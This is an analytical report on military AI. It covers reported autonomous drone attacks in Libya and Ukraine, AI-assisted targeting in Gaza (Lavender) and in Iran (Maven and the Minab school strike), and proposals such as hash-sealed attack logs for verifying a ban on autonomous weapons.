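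Even if the reported Kargu-2 attack were confirmed, it might not have been the first by an autonomous weapon. The Panel also recorded an Israeli-made Harpy in Libya in April 2020, without saying who had supplied it. The Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, finds and attacks radar transmitters by itself. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) classes it as an early autonomous weapon whose simple tracking made it predictable. The Kargu-2 caused more alarm, probably because its reported targets included fleeing soldiers.

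### The violation that the Panel did establish

The Panel found that Turkey had violated the arms embargo by supplying the Kargu-2. It named Turkey as responsible in 21 entries, including this one, on its list of violations in support of the Tripoli government. The embargo was binding and clear, and it applied regardless of autonomy, so supplying remote-controlled drones or howitzers would also have violated it. The Panel treated Turkey's failure to answer its questions properly as a further breach.

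Italy and the EU punished some of the carriers. In February 2020 Italy seized a cargo ship, the Bana, and arrested its captain over a delivery of Turkish weapons. But on 10 June, Turkish frigates stopped a European naval mission from inspecting another ship, the Cirkin, which then unloaded at Misrata. Turkey said the ship was carrying medical supplies, an explanation the Panel called "totally unconvincing". The EU later sanctioned the company that operated the Cirkin, but not the Turkish state.

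Haftar's suppliers fared much the same. Kazakhstan suspended the licences of airlines that had been flying supplies to his side, so the United Arab Emirates used its own military transport planes instead. The Panel counted at least 505 Russian military cargo flights to Libya in 2020. With so many governments breaking the embargo at once, each could assume it would not be singled out. Turkey also benefited from its violation, since the Panel judged Turkish technology decisive in Haftar's defeat in western Libya.

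Governments reacted even less to the possible autonomous attack. The UN declined to comment and passed the Panel's report to its sanctions committee, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The ICRC included the episode in its online casebook on the law of war as the case study *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. No government is known to have accused Turkey of violating a norm on autonomous weapons. This silence is weak evidence that governments accepted such attacks, because the Panel had given them little to react to.

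### How a drone follows a target without its pilot

A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. Jamming can drown out the radio signals that carry the video and the pilot's commands, and the curve of the earth can block those signals when the drone flies low and far away.

With automatic guidance, the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight. While the radio link still works, the pilot marks a target on the screen, such as a truck. A small computer on the drone records what that part of the image looks like. In each new video frame, it finds the closest match, measures how far the match is from the centre, and turns the drone towards it. This tracking doesn't need a radio link, so the drone can continue after jamming cuts the connection. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* describes such a system, along with software that navigates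 without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored maps.

In this case a person has chosen the truck, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon. A drone that selects its own target searches the video for anything resembling the tanks or soldiers in its training data, then chooses one to attack. Its operator may have chosen only the area. Tracking software can err by losing the truck or drifting onto something beside it, while selection software can err by attacking a tractor that no person has looked at.

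Drones whose software proposes targets to the pilot fall between the two. In October 2026, Radio Svoboda quoted a Ukrainian as saying that AI could detect a target a kilometre away, before the pilot saw it, and mark it with a square. If the pilot decides whether to attack, this is AI-assisted targeting. A software change that let the drone attack whatever it had marked could make it an autonomous weapon.

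### The reported test near Chasiv Yar

The strongest claim of autonomous killing in Ukraine comes from a single source, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. In June 2026 he told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked without human input. Kokhanovskyy said nobody could watch the video and that "everything it sees will be killed". Human pilots then flew other drones to the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck.

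UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that the attack happened this way. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed his account. He works in the industry that would sell such drones, and no one has published recordings or named a victim. Accounts of the setting also conflict. Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but in mid-2024 Russia was the one attacking Chasiv Yar.

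His account is still more specific than the Panel's paragraph on Libya, since it gives a place, a number of drones and a result. It is also technically plausible. Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian military expert, told Komersant Ukrainian that the "Terminator" mode was software rather than a type of drone. He said it took over when a drone lost contact, and that the drone then analysed the situation and decided for itself whether to attack.

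Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian military aircraft at their bases is better known but harder to classify. Ukraine said the drones used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. People had chosen the airfields and the kind of target in advance, but the software may have chosen which aircraft to hit.

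Evidence about Russian drones comes largely from Ukrainian sources. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, has said Russia uses exploding drones that identify and strike targets without an operator. Shevchuk's *Artificial intelligence is already on the front lines* describes him examining a captured one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the Lancet, an exploding drone that Russia has used widely in Ukraine, reportedly includes autonomous targeting. A captured drone can show what its software can do, but Russian troops may still choose most targets themselves.

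### How common autonomous attacks are

Neither army publishes how many of its attacks involve AI, let alone how many take place without an operator. The available figures are mostly counts of products. In late 2024, Ukraine was using dozens of domestic AI systems on its drones, but only a small part of its fleet had them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. The Ukrainian defence ministry later said that more than 70 systems were in use and more than 200 companies were making AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants every drone on the front line to have AI and computer vision, and says that a human operator makes the final decision on targets.

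Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones accounted for more than 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). This figure does not measure autonomy, because it includes drones that people steer all the way to the target.

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that the Russian and Ukrainian armies were racing to develop AI drones but that neither was using them at scale. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration but reports significant progress in partial autonomy.

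Reports from 2026 suggest that use has grown since then. In October, Radio Svoboda headlined a report "Found it, hit it. Already without an operator", and LB.ua reported that AI drones were being used more and were becoming harder to jam. But Komersant Ukrainian had reported in June that drones like those in the Chasiv Yar test were not yet in wide use, and UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026) concluded in September that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

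These reports conflict less than they seem to, because a drone that flies its last few hundred metres alone is "without an operator" at the moment of impact even if a pilot picked the target. This kind of guidance has probably become common, at least on the Ukrainian side, while attacks on people or vehicles selected by software alone are probably still rare or experimental. Secrecy makes the second judgement much less certain than the first.

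### Whether the attacks broke a rule

Even if the worst reports from both countries are true, one can argue that nobody violated a norm on AI. No treaty banned autonomous weapons in 2020 or 2024, and only about 30 countries had called for a ban by 2020, according to AI Frontiers. The 2019 CCW principles require that people remain responsible for an attack, but not that they select each target. The reported targets were military convoys, soldiers and a truck. Retreating soldiers are lawful targets unless they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight.

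That argument is largely right about any special norm on AI. It is weaker on humanitarian law, because no one can call off an attack by a drone with no video link. CSIS quotes a captured Russian who saw only drones on the battlefield until surrendering. Soldiers can surrender to a drone if someone is watching through its camera, but if no one is, its software has to recognise the gesture of surrender and respond to it. If the drones near Chasiv Yar really attacked everything they detected, their operators needed good reason to believe that no civilians were there, and had no way of sparing a soldier who gave up.

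Ukraine's rules are not much clearer. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry currently prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify targets, but also, in the same article, that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. In spring 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI, only a white paper without legal force. The ban may therefore not have existed at the time of the reported test. Small Wars Journal says that Ukraine also prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's promotion of drones that steer themselves to the target.

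Ukraine abstained on the UN's December 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, which Russia opposed. Ukraine signed the REAIM text in February 2026, well over a year after the reported test. No foreign government is known to have penalised either country for autonomous attacks. It is doubtful that there was a norm to violate or a proven attack to punish, so we can learn little from their impunity about whether punishment would work.

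### Imitation and military need

Even without a precedent from Libya, both armies had strong reasons to adopt these systems, mainly jamming. AI has also raised the accuracy of small piloted drones from 30–50% to about 80%, according to Kirichenko (2025). Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants to keep them out of danger. No Ukrainian or Russian official is known to have cited the Kargu-2 as a justification.

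Some Ukrainian soldiers do cite Russian conduct. Illia, a National Guard soldier, told AI Frontiers that if Russia used methods that violated the norms of warfare, "we must respond accordingly". According to the same article, Russian troops had disguised themselves as civilians and used human shields, and Ukraine had changed its drone training so that pilots treated more ambiguous targets as threats. This resembles the precedent effect, but the Russian troops reportedly broke older rules that protect civilians, not a norm on AI. Humanitarian law does not let an army attack civilians because its enemy has done so.

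Other soldiers in the article wanted limits. One drone commander thought AI should only guide munitions to coordinates that people had set, and another soldier said a human must take part in every stage. These are a handful of interviews from one side of the war, and there is no comparable evidence on how Russian soldiers justify their use of AI.

The war in Ukraine has influenced what other countries buy and practise. NATO opened a training centre with Ukraine that works on AI, and the German company Stark developed an exploding drone with autonomous targeting. Britain's StormShroud drone, which AI Frontiers also mentions, jams enemy radar, so it is poor evidence that Britain now accepts machines that choose whom to kill. Governments may be copying Ukraine because its drones work, and they might have done so even if someone had punished the first autonomous attack.

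Official doctrine shows less sign of change. The United States revised its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, two years after the UN report on Libya, and kept the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that states may adapt to reports of autonomous attacks before anyone confirms them, and that the first state to make such attacks normal will change what others expect. Both predictions are reasonable, but the article names no government that changed its policy because of the Chasiv Yar report.

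Practice could change without any government announcing a new doctrine. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), Amy McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will lead armies to remove humans from targeting completely. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* describes a less visible risk, in which armies keep a human in the process but give that person more targets than anyone could review. Bode and Huelss's theory suggests that a pilot who once chose every target may come to approve only the search area, while the defense ministry still calls this human control.

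## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

As far as outsiders know, an Israeli or American officer approved every AI-assisted strike in Gaza and Iran, so the software did not count as an autonomous weapon. Critics object that officers approved targets so quickly, or on such poor information, that the human decision was a formality.

### How Lavender marked people in Gaza

Most of what the public knows about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, comes from Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published on 3 April. Its main sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and spoke anonymously.

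According to the officers, the army gave Lavender data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned what these people had in common, such as whom they messaged and how often they changed phones. It then scored most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 by how closely they matched the pattern. People set the threshold score for treating someone as a suspect, so they could lengthen or shorten the list of suspects by changing it. The list held as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

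The army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. About two weeks into the war, it let officers adopt the lists without checking why the software had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on the list by mistake. The officers said that police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name could score highly. But the army did not bomb everyone on the list, so nobody can calculate the number of wrongful deaths from these figures.

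One officer reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person working without a break could approve all 37,000 names in less than nine days. Checking the target's sex could catch some errors, because the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks, but it was no help with the harder and more important judgement of whether a man was a fighter or a police officer.

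Lavender was one of several systems. The Conversation describes Habsora, which identified buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy?, which alerted the army when a person marked by Lavender returned home, often to a family. If Lavender marked the wrong person, the result could therefore be an attack on a whole household.

According to Abraham's sources, the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war. For a senior militant commander, they said, it sometimes accepted more than 100. Army commanders, not the software, set these limits, but Lavender greatly increased the number of people to whom the limits applied.

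### What Israel denied and what others confirmed

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with an Israeli officer's earlier remarks. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, which Abraham cites, the head of an AI centre in Israel's signals intelligence unit described software that found "dangerous" people by comparing them with known ones. The officer also said that humans made the decisions. The army and its critics therefore disagree more about how carefully people checked the software's results than about whether such software exists.

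The reported tolerance for civilian deaths has the best later confirmation. In December 2024, The New York Times reported in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, even on lower-ranking fighters. The military acknowledged changing its rules but said it still obeyed the law. The 37,000 names, the 10% error rate and the 20-second reviews still depend mainly on the anonymous officers' accounts. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared these accounts with the Guardian, so a second newsroom could examine them, but they came from the same officers.

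### Few consequences tied to the software

The UN Secretary-General said he was deeply troubled by the reports about AI in Gaza. Two days after the article, the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on the war that also criticised the use of AI in military decisions that might contribute to international crimes. The statement and the resolution had few consequences for Israel.

Israel faced heavier consequences for the war as a whole, but these could have been imposed even if Lavender had never existed. In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 arms export licences, citing restrictions on aid and the treatment of detainees. It had reached no firm conclusion about the bombing. In November the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister, mainly over the denial of food and other essentials to civilians.

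The closest thing to a penalty for the technology came from a company. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Intelligence officers had said the recordings helped them choose bombing targets. But Microsoft objected to mass surveillance, not to brief reviews of targets, and the unit had reportedly moved the data before the cutoff.

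### Maven and the pace of the war on Iran

The Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir, combines intelligence and strike planning in one program. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, planners click, drag and drop to finish in minutes what used to take hours or days. Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026).

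The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. On the first day, that averaged roughly one target every 86 seconds. Many people worked at once, and planners could have prepared targets long before the war, so they may have had more than 86 seconds to check each target.

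Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said in March that AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had so little time to review targets that meaningful human control was becoming harder to ensure. No public record shows how long officers spent on a typical target in Iran, so Feldstein's warning is not supported even by the kind of anonymous testimony that exists for Gaza.

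### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons. Iranian authorities said more than 150 people died, about 120 of them schoolchildren. Other counts go as high as 175. According to a UN transcript, Farida Shaheed, the UN special rapporteur on education, gave that figure in March.

The evidence suggests that the missile was aimed at the school building and did not stray from a target in the Revolutionary Guard compound beside it. Shaheed told the Human Rights Council that precision munitions had struck the school and other buildings in the compound individually, according to Al Jazeera's *UN rights chief urges US to conclude probe*. In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite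 possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

The mission, a panel of independent experts, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking indiscriminately. It found no sign that anyone was using the school for military purposes. According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the mission thought American forces had gone beyond negligence because they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and attacked anyway.

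Even some people who take the allegations seriously have criticized that finding. The legal scholar Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness because investigators must show what the attackers knew, and the mission had no American cooperation. It wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to the newsletter *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

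### Old intelligence, ignored warnings or too much trust in AI

O'Connor lists three explanations that American officials have given to the press: outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

The evidence for outdated intelligence is the strongest. The site had been part of the military compound, and later satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school. Semafor notes that reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military. An American official told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Ynetnews adds that, according to the mission, the United States had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, planners also relied on a new report that they had not properly verified.

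The records may have gone uncorrected because officers ignored warnings. Public information showed that the site was a school, and the mission considered the school clearly identifiable. But a public warning may never reach the officer who approves a strike. To show that officers ignored a warning, investigators would have to find out who received it and when.

There is less direct evidence that over-reliance on AI caused the strike. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and human error was the probable cause. Semafor's sources also blamed people. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes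 the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

All of these sources have reasons to protect either the technology or the people who bought it. Their explanation is still plausible, because people were attacking the wrong buildings based on old records long before AI. The three explanations are also compatible. An outdated database entry does harm only when someone acts on it, and a system that turns entries into strike plans within minutes leaves less time to notice the mistake.

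Minab also shows that more time alone does not make an officer's approval a real judgement. In Gaza, officers reportedly had little time and no duty to look at the evidence. But an officer who spent an hour on the Minab file could have reached the same wrong conclusion if everything in it was out of date. To exercise judgement, officers also need the authority to refuse and information from outside the record under review, such as a recent photograph.

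### An inquiry without published findings

The Pentagon had opened a formal investigation by mid-March, after a preliminary assessment pointed to an American missile, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). A US official told the Associated Press that the military almost immediately had evidence that the school had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

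Investigators from outside CENTCOM gave the command their findings in April. The official who spoke to CNN blamed the later delay on the need to examine the failures further. According to Shalev, Cooper acknowledged in May that the inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. President Donald Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked a girls' school intentionally.

Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had still published none of the findings.

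The plan to wait for the elections suggests that officials expected the findings to embarrass the government. Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to Republican losses. But voters had many reasons to dislike the war, so those losses were not a penalty for Minab.

### Could AI have prevented the strike?

A program that compared old and new satellite images of every target might have flagged the school's new walls for human review. A computer can repeat such a check thousands of times without getting tired. This is the most practical argument that AI can reduce civilian harm, and Minab supports it because the signs of a mistake were visible in satellite images.

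Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, accepts that the technology could help but doubts that it will by default. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors if it merely copied existing military tasks. Lewis said that developers do not supply features that protect civilians because armed forces rarely ask for them. He thinks that checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

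Existing accuracy figures do little to settle the matter. According to Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions (Air Force Times). The software has probably improved since then. In any case, the mistake at Minab was about the building's use, so object recognition was not the main difficulty.

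More accurate targeting could still harm more civilians if it led to many more strikes. Suppose 4% of an air force's strikes hit the wrong target, so 100 strikes produce four mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but lets the air force carry out 300 strikes, there will be six mistakes. Defenders of AI targeting can reply that a faster campaign may end a war sooner. The war on Iran had not ended after nearly nine months, although Cooper reportedly told Washington in July that the target list was mostly exhausted.

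### Gaza as a precedent for Iran

| Question | Lavender in Gaza | Maven and the Minab strike |
|---|---|---|
| Was the rule clear and accepted? | Humanitarian law was clear, but no agreed rule set a minimum for human review | The same, though the United States was also bound politically by its own 2023 declaration on military AI |
| Was a violation established? | No public finding ties a particular unlawful strike to Lavender | UN experts found reasonable grounds to allege a war crime, but not that AI caused it |
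| Who responded, and at what cost? | UN bodies criticised the use of AI, at little cost to Israel | UN bodies condemned the strike, and the United States has faced no known sanction for it |
| What happened next? | Israel continued the war and later joined the attack on Iran | The United States continued its strikes and rejected the UN findings |

Neither Israel nor the United States is a party to Additional Protocol I, but both accept that they must distinguish civilians from fighters. Israel disputed the facts about Lavender. The White House said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department gave the mission's report no credibility. Neither government argued that targets could be chosen without human approval. They therefore did not challenge the broad norm of human responsibility, but their defences give little indication of how much attention it requires.

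The reaction to Minab was stronger and more specific than the reaction to Lavender. The Human Rights Council held an urgent debate within weeks, where the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, spoke of "visceral horror" and called for accountability, according to OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk*. Human Rights Watch (2026) called on the United States to investigate the attack as a war crime. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran later urged the United States to compensate the victims, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). A missile strike on a classroom is easier to condemn than a score in a database, and much of this criticism would have been the same if planners had not used AI.

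During the debate in March, Iran's foreign minister said that American and Israeli impunity was "the direct result" of silence over atrocities in Palestine, Lebanon and elsewhere. He represented a party to the war and was speaking about lawlessness in general, not AI. No American official is known to have cited Gaza as a reason for using Maven or for shortening the review of targets.

The United States also began developing this technology independently. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, six years before the war in Gaza, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy to secure American dominance. Nothing public suggests that American commanders adopted the reported Israeli limits on civilian deaths. Israel and the United States planned the war on Iran together, so their officers may well have exchanged methods. But that would show imitation of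 a useful technique, which could have happened even if Israel had faced sanctions over Lavender.

The public evidence therefore shows only that AI-assisted targeting in Iran came after its use in Gaza. Impunity may still have had a less traceable effect, because the accounts of 20-second reviews did not lead governments to agree on a minimum standard for approving targets. Even the REAIM text of February 2026 did not set one. Israel and the United States, which had declined to sign it, attacked Iran later that month.

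## Proving that a military AI rule was broken, and by whom

UN experts could say whose missile hit the school in Minab, but not how large a part software had played in choosing the target. Governments that want to punish a breach of a rule on military AI will often face the same difficulty.

### Four separate findings

An accuser has to establish four things:

1. An attack took place.
2. A particular state carried it out.
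3. A machine made decisions that the rule reserves for people.
4. The conduct broke a rule that applied to that state.

Evidence linking a weapon to a state does not by itself show that the weapon broke a rule or who ordered its use. In Libya, the UN Panel identified a Turkish-made drone and the state that had supplied it, but did not show that the drone had chosen a target. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* makes a similar point about cyberattacks. Investigators may learn which state's system acted without learning which unit deployed it or who was in command.

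The hardest thing to prove is usually how much the machine decided. Sarin leaves chemical traces, which are strong evidence of a violation because no army may use sarin. Armed drones, by contrast, are legal, and a drone may carry the same camera, computer and explosive whether a pilot or the software picks the target. As the physicist Jürgen Altmann explains in *Verification Is Possible* (2024), the only difference may be in the control software, so both kinds of attack can leave the same wreckage. Inspecting drones in advance would not help much, because armies would resist showing inspectors their software and could load a different version soon after the inspection.

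Even a complete record of an attack may not settle whether a rule was broken. The American directive on autonomous weapons in force in 2013 relied on a human operator to "select" targets. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) asked in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* whether the operator had to move a cursor over the target or could just say "Go".

Careful drafting can make a rule easier to enforce. The CCW expert group's December draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), counts a weapon as autonomous even if a person has set the parameters of its target. It also says that states should limit such a weapon's operating time, area and number of attacks, and use it only against military objects. Investigators can measure an area or count attacks more easily than they can judge whether a commander exercised enough control.

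### The drone without an antenna

The best physical evidence of an autonomous attack so far comes from Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, where a Russian drone sent to attack a gas station on 6 July 2026 missed the propane tanks, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Ukrainian investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, but did find an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that hobbyists can buy for a few hundred dollars. The onboard AI had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks and selected them as its target.

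The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio. Investigators would still have to rule out a fibre-optic cable, which pilots on both sides use to avoid jamming. They would also have to find out whether someone had loaded the position or a picture of those particular tanks before launch, which would make the drone more like a guided missile. The drone's software and mission file could show this, if they survived the explosion and investigators could read them. Ukraine is a party to the war, so other governments may want their own experts to examine the computer.

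### What other evidence can show

Investigators can learn from a recovered processor what a drone was able to do, but they would need an intact memory that recorded its mode to learn whether it was in manual or automatic mode on its last flight.

Supply-chain tracing helps more with identifying the state responsible. Investigators can use a serial number to trace a part from the manufacturer to a distributor and then to a buyer, unless it passed through shops and shell companies. Tracing cannot show who or what chose the target.

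Radio intercepts can reveal a pilot's commands or a video feed at the moment of attack. The absence of a signal is harder to interpret, because the pilot may have marked the target before jamming cut the link, or the listeners may have been out of range. A working link does not prove human control, since the person watching the video may not have made any of the decisions.

Video can show a drone circling, changing direction or passing over one vehicle to hit another. Altmann suggests two signs that would justify an inquiry: reactions that seem too fast for a person, and a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could plausibly control. Neither sign would prove a violation, and an army can edit the footage it publishes.

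Survivors can describe an attack but cannot tell which mode the software was in. Developers and drone crews may know, as Kokhanovskyy said he did about the test near Chasiv Yar. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers whistleblowers and staff interviews as ways to check rules on large-scale AI computing. It finds both relatively simple to arrange, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. A small drone unit has fewer potential whistleblowers than a large data centre.

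The attacker's own logs would usually be the best evidence. According to Altmann, armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks. But the accused state holds the logs and can alter, delete or withhold them.

### Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records

In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to make such logs trustworthy without revealing military secrets as the fighting goes on. It relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Under a treaty that required human control of every attack, the system would work as follows:

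1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. The state keeps this record. A device called a "glass box", whose design is public, computes the record's hash and stores it with the time of the command to attack.
3. The station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon. That box also records when the weapon fired and a hash of the weapon's own data. The command must come before the shot.
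4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes, which look like gibberish.
5. If an attack later seems suspicious, the organisation asks for the original record, computes its hash again and checks that it matches the one on deposit.

Suppose a drone destroys a truck at 14:03, and the treaty organisation asks for the record eight months later. If no operator gave a command, there should be no hash from the control station for that attack. The state could stage a video afterwards, but it would not match any hash on deposit.

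A treaty could also make failure to produce a matching record a violation in itself, so investigators would no longer have to prove what the machine decided. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that a state refusing to cooperate has something to hide. But because wars destroy control stations, the treaty would have to excuse some missing records, and a violator could falsely claim that its records were lost in the fighting.

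A matching hash proves only that nobody changed the record after the deposit. A state could feed false video to the control station from the start while an officer pressed buttons for show. It could also use unregistered drones. Altmann acknowledges that researchers have not yet studied cheating systematically.

The record also cannot prove that the operator thought about the target. An officer who approved a strike after 20 seconds would still leave a valid record. But investigators could use it to check the timing and see what was on the screen, which outsiders cannot do for strikes in Gaza.

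Small exploding drones pose a more practical problem because they destroy their own recorders. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station before impact, but the jamming that leads armies to use autonomous drones can also block that transmission. He expects the extra cost to be negligible relative to that of the weapons, which is plausible for a large reusable aircraft but less so for the cheap drones that both armies in Ukraine use up in huge numbers.

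In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose adding routine inspections of factories and bases, along with national intelligence. They think these would expose any programme large enough to be a serious strategic threat. Smaller efforts could go unnoticed, as the reported test near Chasiv Yar did for two years.

### Later proposals

Altmann's 2024 version of the scheme lets the treaty organisation collect hashes through a secure connection and pick some attacks at random to check. States could also start before any treaty exists by depositing hashes with an intermediary they trust. An army that expected false accusations would have some reason to do this voluntarily.

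*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests building the check into drones' chips, so that states could prove to each other that their drones require a human decision. This would prevent some violations rather than record them. It would work only if states used the approved chips, and the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently needed no more than a consumer computer.

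*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems to identified people or organisations and checking the systems' actions against legal rules as they operate. The paper's definition of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons, but it lists participants outside the framework as one of the framework's limits.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep provisions in the CCW draft under discussion that would make lethal autonomous weapons traceable and explainable. Traceability would help an outside investigator only if the state had to hand over the records. The December 2025 version of the draft required states to have effective "internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents, which leaves the evidence with the accused state.

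### When better attribution deters attacks

Uncertainty about one attacker can also encourage others. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, show why in a mathematical model of cyberattacks, in which several states might attack one defender. The defender sees only imperfect evidence and can make three kinds of mistake:

- A false alarm is a response to an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported a suspected Russian intrusion that was really a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch.
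- A missed attack is one that the defender fails to notice, as when Iran blamed Stuxnet's damage on faulty parts and other ordinary causes.
- Misidentification means blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998 the United States blamed Iraq for breaking into military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

The defender retaliates against a suspect if *y* > 1 − *β*, where *β* is the probability that the suspect is guilty and *y* is the benefit of punishing a guilty state, on a scale where the harm of punishing an innocent one is 1. If *y* is 0.4, the defender must be more than 60% sure of the suspect's guilt.

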